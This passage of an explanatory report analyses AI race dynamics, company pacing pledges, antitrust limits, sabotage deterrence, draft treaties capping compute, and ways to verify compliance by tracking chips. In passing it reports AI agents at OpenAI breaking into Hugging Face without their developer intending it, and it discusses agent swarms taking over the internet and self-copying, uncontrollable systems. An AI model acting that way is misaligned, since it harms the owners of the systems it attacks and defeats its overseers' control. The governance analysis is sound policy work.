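For example, if only A rushes, there is an 80% chance that no disaster occurs and, if so, an 80% chance that A wins. A therefore gets 64 on average, minus 0.2*L* for the risk of disaster.

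If B is careful, A gets 47.5 − 0.05*L* by being careful and 64 − 0.2*L* by rushing, so caution is better when *L* is above 110. If B rushes, A gets 16 − 0.2*L* by being careful and 35 − 0.3*L* by rushing, so caution is better only when *L* is above 190. Below 110 the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides rush. Between 110 and 190 it is an assurance game, and each side is careful if it is confident enough that the other will be. Above 190, each side is careful whatever it expects the other to do.

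In the assurance game, the trust that A needs falls quickly as the loss grows. At *L* = 120, A should be careful only if it thinks B is more than 82% likely to be careful, but at *L* = 150 the threshold is 40%.

Each side's incentive to rush depends on how bad and how likely it believes a disaster to be. Suppose *L* is 50, but both sides come to believe that one side's rushing alone leads to disaster 27% of the time instead of 20%. Neither would then rush against a careful rival, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Convincing evidence of danger can thus reduce the penalties needed to deter rushing.

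But both sides have to accept the evidence. If A believes *L* is 200 and B believes it is 50, A is careful and B rushes. The chance of disaster is then 20%, and if no disaster happens, B will probably win the prize. Companies may also be harder to convince than governments. In any disaster short of extinction, a company's loss is only a small part of the world's, so its *L* may be below 110 even when a government's is above 190.

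*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can backfire, and the game can show how. At *L* = 200 both sides are careful, and the risk is 5%. Now suppose a new technique halves the danger of rushing, to 10% if one side rushes and 15% if both do. Rushing becomes the better choice whatever the other side does, so both rush and the risk triples to 15%. A larger improvement could still reduce the overall risk. If the technique made rushing as safe as being careful, both sides could rush without adding any risk.

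### Promises to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wanted this to be an international effort (CNN, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

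The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is equally consistent with a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, since a company avoids going first in both. The two games differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals were slowing down, and signing a statement doesn't reveal that. OpenAI's own statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

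Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training, although its rivals had not agreed to do the same. This fits the idea that a company becomes more careful when it raises its estimate of the danger. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a company with a serious security failure has to stop and fix it whatever its competitors are doing.

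The most detailed plan came in September from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which competes closely with OpenAI. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was now speeding up its own development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures, which wasn't true when people proposed a pause in 2023.

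His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did.

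Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the call for pacing and said his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model would limit misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

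Both companies therefore promised the step that sets them back least in the race. A limit on progress would slow a company down, while evaluators need not, and Amodei made the limit depend on coordination. Based on the models, we would expect even sincere competitors to behave this way.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubted that the first step would achieve much by itself. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replied that those supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

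Karpf's objection is strongest if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a credible report that a rival is being careful would be useful even without a penalty. Evaluators could provide that reassurance by reporting on a company's precautions without revealing how capable its unreleased models are. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities could make a race more dangerous.

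### What antitrust law allows

Any company can decide on its own to test a model for longer or release it later, but agreeing with competitors to do so is legally riskier. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, such an agreement could count as one to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

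Sharing technical information about dangers is legally much safer. In 2014, US antitrust authorities said that companies could generally share information on cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this statement a useful model for AI safety, but warns that it may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to review a planned collaboration in advance.

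Amodei wanted the government to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust authorities, was suspicious of companies that sought both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

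Ferguson's suspicion points to a conflict, because having fewer competitors reduces the danger in most versions of the race model but usually means higher prices and less choice in an ordinary market. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules while protected by an antitrust waiver.

Legal limits on every developer would avoid part of this problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei calling regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. The magazine objects that small companies would find heavy regulation harder to afford than Anthropic would. A rule that applied only to the most expensive training runs would address some of that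 concern.

Without government involvement, companies can let in outside evaluators, share warnings and safety research, and slow down individually. But they probably can't agree on a shared limit on how fast they develop AI, and they can't force foreign competitors to comply with one. If only American companies slowed down, others might catch up. Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's proposal.

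### The argument for keeping a lead

Some people draw nearly the opposite lesson from the race models. If close races are dangerous, it may be safest for the more careful side to have a long lead and use it to take precautions. On this view, American companies shouldn't slow down until they are far enough ahead, and holding back their rivals, for example with export controls on advanced chips, makes the world safer.

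The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this. When every team knows the others' capabilities and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster, while one that is ahead by 1 chooses complete safety. Amodei also wanted to preserve the American lead, and he thought a coordinated slowdown could do so.

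But the side that is behind can respond by rushing. In the two-player game with *L* = 50, if A has a moderate lead and is careful, B wins 20% of the time by being careful and 50% by rushing. B gets 16.5 on average if it is careful and 30 if it rushes, so it rushes, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If A's lead is so large that B wins only 2% of the time by being careful and 10% by rushing, B loses 0.6 on average if it is careful and 2 if it rushes, so it no longer has a reason to rush. Compared with parity, a lead large enough to discourage the rival can therefore be safer, while a smaller one may be more dangerous.

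Turning a short lead into a long one could mean going through the most dangerous part of the race. It may also be impossible. Axios reported that Chinese models whose weights anyone can download were closing the gap with American ones. Even a long lead would help only if the leader were the more careful side. Each government will assume that it is, but the July break-in happened at one of the leading American companies.

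*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and disputes that racing is in a country's interest at all. A country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too, so it may end up with more risk and no larger lead. The paper also argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning. If so, the prize in the game is smaller than 100. At *L* = 50, cutting the prize to 40 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

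*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) also models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as each country gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is moderate.

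### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries could instead threaten to stop a rival that gets too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They reasoned that if a state saw a rival rushing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), it would see a threat to its survival and sabotage the project. The sabotage could start with covert interference in training and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Since every major power could do this to the others, none would expect such a project to succeed. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

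In the two-player game, the threat of retaliation makes rushing less rewarding. At *L* = 50, a side facing a careful rival gains 9 by rushing instead of being careful. A 20% chance of losing more than 45 to retaliation would remove that gain. The threat could therefore deter rushing where neither trust nor fear of disaster is enough, and it requires no treaty.

A state can stop a rival's dash for advanced AI only if it recognises the dash in time. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary commercial one, and AI can improve gradually without crossing an obvious line. A state might therefore attack a harmless project by mistake or wait until it is too late. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, as Amodei fears, states would have even less time to decide.

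Sabotage may also only delay a project. The owners of a damaged data centre can train the model elsewhere if they still have the code and the data, and their researchers will still know what they have learned. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its projects, move them underground or finish them sooner, all of which would make the race harder to supervise. An attack on a data centre could also lead to war between countries with nuclear weapons.

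Supporters can reply that states already spy on one another's AI projects and could already attack them, so the danger exists whether or not any state adopts such attacks as a doctrine. Openly discussing which projects would provoke an attack might then prevent mistakes. But the threat of attack deters a government only if it knows which actions would provoke one, and the two sides would have to agree on those actions before a crisis.

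## What an agreement on advanced AI would limit

Governments that want to avoid both a race and sabotage would have to agree on what none of them may do. Researchers, companies and political leaders have proposed five main kinds of limit, and an agreement could combine several. One restricts compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems.

| Design | What it forbids | Who has to join | When it applies | Danger it addresses |
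|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Particular uses or abilities of AI | Every state that could cross the line | Permanently | Mostly misuse |
| Shared testing | Releasing a model that hasn't passed agreed tests | Countries that host or buy from leading developers | Until each model passes | Both, but only after release |
| Compute cap | Training runs above a set size | Every country with enough advanced chips | From the start until members raise the cap | Both |
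| Conditional halt | Development beyond a set level of ability | Every developer near that level | From that level until safety research reaches a milestone | Mainly unaligned AI |
| Joint project | Rival projects to build the most capable AI | Countries that host those projects | For as long as members keep the project's monopoly | Mainly unaligned AI |

### Red lines

States have long set red lines for weapons. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials wanted states to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons at the convention's review conference in November 2026.

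Bans on particular uses of AI mostly prevent misuse, because people can obey them. A government can keep a promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons by keeping AI away from the launch controls. But it can't guarantee that its companies' AI will never break into other people's computers unless the companies know how to make AI do what they intend. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though such break-ins were already a crime and OpenAI didn't intend the attack.

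Governments could instead forbid anyone to build AI with certain abilities. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives as examples systems that can copy themselves without help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level or do a large share of today's mental work. Such a ban would address unaligned AI more directly, but Finke acknowledges that nobody has defined levels of ability in a way that would prevent evasion. A ban on systems that can do much of people's work would also delay many of AI's benefits, whereas a ban on a few military uses would delay almost none.

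### Testing before release

In September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and South Africa, called for mandatory testing of the most capable models before deployment. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they also wanted UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and convene governments when an AI system crosses a defined level of ability. The call isn't binding and doesn't specify that level. Neither the United States nor China signed it. The organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

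Testing can reveal what a malicious user could do with a model and some signs that the model is unaligned. It delays each model's benefits only for as long as the tests take, unless the model fails. Other governments could start without the two leading countries by requiring tests for any model sold in their markets.

However, a test before release comes too late if the danger arises inside the developer's own systems, as it did in July. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that such tests fall far short, partly because companies are trying to build systems that could overpower a country's security services and no known technique would keep those systems under control. On this view, governments have to stop the most dangerous models from being built.

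### A draft treaty, article by article

The most detailed plan for doing so is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of unaligned AI. They called the treaty's numbers guesses and acknowledged that governments were not yet willing to sign anything like it.

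Under Article I, each member promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Under Article III, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body that manages the detailed rules. Scher and colleagues thought a halt would fail without both countries and would eventually need nearly every other country too. They estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if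 only the two countries paused.

Article IV of the draft caps compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
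| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the cap is below what developers had already reached. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were over the cap by mid-2025. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

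Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how it was used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴, so the owner of a smaller cluster would find it hard to break the cap. The technical body would coordinate tracking of new chips from the factory onwards.

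Article VIII restricts research, because better methods could make the cap useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

operations after *n* years. After a little over four years this is 10²², which 16 chips could perform in a week without anyone's approval. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

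Rules on chips alone could not stop such research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers used less computing capacity than eight H100s provide to work out around half of the new methods behind two well-known models. The draft lets anyone own the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring. Article IX therefore requires each member to set up an agency that tells researchers what the rules are and penalises those who break them.

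Articles X to XII cover inspections, disputes and enforcement. If sanctions and diplomacy fail, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of any country that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined. The other members promise not to retaliate. Putting this threat in writing reduces the danger that a government unknowingly provokes an attack. But the council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence in deciding whether to attack a nuclear power.

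Under Article XIII, the technical body can test the models that members are still allowed to train and tighten the limits if AI is advancing anyway. Article XIV lets the council amend the treaty by consensus, so two governments could change the rules for every member. Under Article XV, the treaty has no end date. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it has to give up or disable its large chip clusters first, and the others may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence.

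The draft treaty would reduce the risk of unaligned AI and keep malicious users from getting more capable models, but it would do little about misuse of existing ones. It might delay by decades any benefits that require more capable general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues wrote that it would also give up the American lead in AI, impose losses on industry, risk leaks of secrets through inspections and create surveillance powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They considered these drawbacks smaller than the danger of a race.

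In August 2025, they assumed that limiting the training of new models would be enough, because existing models weren't obviously capable enough to contribute much to AI research. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control what people use models for, which is harder and more intrusive. Their assumption is less plausible now. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, a treaty signed today would need stricter rules than the 2025 draft.

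### Stopping at an agreed level of ability

A conditional halt lets development continue until models reach a dangerous level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November 2026. He wanted companies to agree on limits that none would cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

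Pachocki suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Pachocki expected new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he didn't know which ones and didn't propose that range as the limit.

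Perplexity is easier to measure than danger, but it may not reflect how dangerous a model is. Exame notes that companies use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured in the first stage. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model. Pachocki recommended combining perplexity with other measures for this reason.

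His proposal is mainly about unaligned AI and would do nothing about misuse of models below the limit. It would delay fewer benefits than the 2025 draft, since developers could keep improving their models until they reached the limit. But Pachocki thought AI could help make fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, so developers might reach the limit before they had agreed on it. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supported common limits but argued that voluntary ones give an advantage to any country or company that ignores them.

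### One project instead of several

Governments could also end the race by replacing the rival projects with a joint one. Finke reasoned that a single project could spend more time on safety, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that mergers usually make a race safer.

A merger would not solve the problem of how to build safe AI, however. The joint project would still need rules on when to stop and when to continue, and if its system were unaligned, there might be no other project able to oppose it. A merger would also concentrate power. Fewer groups could misuse the most capable AI, but whoever controlled the project could misuse it on a much larger scale. Finke doubted that many governments would want to create an organisation so powerful compared with any one of them. The wait for AI's benefits would depend on how cautious the project was and how widely it shared its results.

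### When to lift a limit

The members of an agreement need to know what a limit is for before they can decide when to lift it. If they fear unaligned AI, they should lift it once they have good evidence that developers can control more capable systems. If they fear misuse, they also need safeguards that determined users can't bypass, or better defences against the attacks, because a perfectly obedient system would obey a terrorist too. If their main concern is a race to build advanced AI, a joint project might be enough to justify lifting the limit. If it is mass unemployment, they need economic plans.

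Members that agree on the purpose of a limit may still disagree about when to lift it. Suppose that lifting it now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, that each further year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fifth, and that each year of delay forgoes one unit of benefits. A government that values avoiding a catastrophe at 100 units gains 2 units from the first year's reduction in risk, from 10% to 8%. It gains just over 1 unit from the fourth year's reduction and only 0.8 from the fifth's, so it would lift the limit after four years. A government that values avoiding a catastrophe at 200 units would wait seven years. If nobody used the time for safety research, the delay would not reduce the risk.

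Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. To fill this gap for AI, Finke compared possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can check them, how much freedom they leave to each state and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it is not tied to whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last months preparing for a burst of development. Progress in safety is a more accurate condition but harder to judge.

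Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If an agreement had required that no tester could do this before a limit was lifted, the system would have passed the first trial but failed the second.

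Finke recommends a five-year compute cap. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it, covering unaligned AI, misuse and harm to society. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave after four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

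Scher and colleagues suggested similar conditions for ending their halt, including several years of success in alignment research and broad agreement among experts that the methods work. But the two plans work differently when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume development can refuse to extend the cap. Under the 2025 draft, the limits stay until the council changes them, so either the United States or China can keep them in place. This makes Finke's cap more likely to end too soon and the draft's limits more likely to last too long. For anyone who considers a catastrophe far worse than a delay, limits that last too long are the better risk, but governments may find it easier to sign an agreement that expires.

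### What governments have accepted

The United States and China have accepted some limits on how they use AI, but none on its capabilities. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment was easy to make because neither leader had much reason to hand that decision to a machine.

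The United States and China found it harder to agree to broader promises. In February 2026, both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration* reports that 35 of the more than 80 countries present endorsed it, and that officials worried about falling behind rivals with fewer constraints.

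The two countries came closer in November 2026, when President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Bessent's descriptions also differ. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of launching a "major military operation", which would leave out smaller operations.

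The understanding also leaves unclear what a human has to do to be involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, agreed with the understanding but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions remain theirs. Even a precise version could stop a faulty system from starting a war through official channels, but wouldn't restrict the development of more capable AI.

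VOA quotes Trump as rejecting "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence and any rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". He also called the technology "almost completely good" but accepted that it needs careful watching. Bessent opposed restrictions on strategic grounds, saying that a lead for American companies is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

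In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China says that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others' progress. It also calls for AI to remain under human control. The initiative doesn't discuss a slowdown, but its emphasis on equal rights suggests why China might reject a limit that preserved the American lead. The 2025 draft would remove that lead, which might make the draft easier for China to accept and harder for the United States.

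The US government has so far preferred voluntary rules for companies. In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on self-regulation and which Trump called "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections may lead to stricter proposals. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has already called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Congress could impose both on American companies, but an international agreement would be needed to cover Chinese companies.

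## Checking compliance with an AI agreement

A government that limits its own AI developers takes a risk if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. It needs verification, which means gathering and judging evidence of whether the parties are keeping the agreement. Governments have long experience of verifying limits on weapons, much of it discouraging.

### The risk of letting inspectors in

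States could prove their compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) concludes that this is because an inspection that shows a state isn't cheating can also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit. Inspectors need enough access to have a good chance of catching a cheat, but not so much that their own government gains a large military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, states go on arming, even though an agreement would leave them all better off.

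Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never fully reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The limits on large warships worked better because spies could check what shipyards were building.

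Their model shows how good the monitoring has to be. Suppose that in any year a state that cheats has a probability *λ* of completing the forbidden weapon, and that monitoring catches an unfinished attempt with probability *τ*. The attempt costs *k*, and completing the weapon leaves the state better off by *G* than being caught would. Until the other side learns of any cheating, it rewards the state with benefits worth up to *S*. Leaving out a small discount for the future, an agreement can hold if

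[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss of benefits, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. If *λ* is 0.3, *k* is 1, *G* is 20 and *S* is 10, then *τ* has to be at least 29%. If spies and satellites provide only a 10% chance of detection, the agreement also needs inspections. If inspections thorough enough to raise that chance to 29% would also reveal enough to tempt the other side to attack, no agreement is possible.

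This trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons and that have peaceful counterparts in *Dual Use Deception*. Inspectors need to see more when peaceful and military activity look alike, and inspections reveal more about everything else a country does when the technology is widely used.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
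|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections were acceptable partly because they revealed little about anything outside the nuclear industry. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but only those about nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the last cell of the table, which they call the "dead zone". Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and armies and companies will use AI for so many purposes that examining it could expose almost any of their secrets.

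Their pessimism applies most strongly to limits on military AI. A cap on compute would treat military and civilian models alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would still have to distinguish a large training run from other uses of the same chips, but that is a narrower problem. Inspections could still expose secrets, since anyone who copied a model's weights would have most of what makes it valuable.

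The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and point out that nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. It should be easier to measure how much computing someone is doing, because chips draw power and exchange data regardless of what their owner says about them.

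Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could instead restrict what states do with AI and watch for the effects. This requires little access, but it detects a violation only after the damage is done. It might work for a ban on certain cyberattacks, but it would be no use against an unaligned system that nobody could stop.

### How long cheating takes

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to obtain the forbidden capability after it starts to cheat. If monitoring has a chance *p* of catching the violator each year, the chance of catching it within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

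| Chance of detection per year | One-year breakout | Three-year breakout | Five-year breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| 60% | 60% | 94% | 99% |

Mediocre monitoring can therefore be enough if cheating takes a long time. Lengthening the breakout time from one year to three, for example by limiting how many chips anyone can hold outside monitored sites, helps slightly more than doubling the annual chance of detection from 30% to 60%.

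Governments also need time to respond. Suppose monitoring has a 30% chance each year of detecting a violation, and governments take a year to agree on what to do. Then only 51% of violations that take three years to complete would be detected in time, and none of those that take one year.

### Tracking and finding chips

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely on counting chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure, and that data and algorithms take up too little space to find. Large collections of AI chips are expensive, conspicuous and useful mainly for AI. The table lists the main methods and how ready they were in late 2026.

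| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Proposed |
| Declarations by owners | Which chips exist and what they do | Proposed, though some national reporting rules exist |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use by researchers |
| Electricity records | Sites with heavy, constant demand | Proposed for this purpose |
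| On-site inspection | Whether declarations are true | In use for nuclear and chemical sites |
| Security features inside chips | What software the chips ran | On sale, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | What data entered and left | Proposed |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Laboratory prototype |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a declaration matches the results | Proposed |
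| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | In use in other fields |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals on whether they would bring every large enough group of chips under monitoring and keep it there. New chips are the easiest to cover. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, so inspectors at a few sites could follow nearly every new chip to its destination. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, and a secret factory for such chips is not currently feasible.

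Monitoring of existing chips would start with declarations. Baker and colleagues propose that the owners of large clusters confidentially report what they own and what they use it for. Governments will probably find it easier to agree to reports of ownership than reports of use, which would contain the developers' most valuable secrets. A state considering sabotage could also use a list of data centres to choose targets. However, Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite a similar danger.

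Finding hidden chips is the hardest part of checking compliance. The research organisation Epoch AI has located large facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest could be traced too, but that about a million might still be unaccounted for. If governments tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

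Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program recognised every facility that used more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hotel or a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, since millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s.

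The size of a hidden cluster also determines the breakout time. Based on figures in the 2025 draft treaty, an H100 running at full speed performs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations a week. The next table combines that rate with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Real training is slower than this full-speed rate implies.

| Hidden H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Chance of finding the site |
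|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 years | Very low |
| 1,000 | 3 years | Low |
| 10,000 | 4 months | High, unless the owner conceals it |
| 100,000 | 12 days | High, and concealment is difficult |

For a training run of this size, the numbers are fairly encouraging, because the hardest sites to find are also too slow to be an immediate danger. The difficult case is a well-concealed site with 10,000 chips or more. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out such sites, but they relied on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

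### Finding out what chips are doing

The operator of a known data centre can still break the rules, because chips that answer customers' questions can also train a forbidden model. Some AI chips have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could record everything the chip does. Companies including Nvidia and Huawei have also built or announced chips with Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data so that each sees only the result. An inspector could then learn whether a model passed a test without seeing the model.

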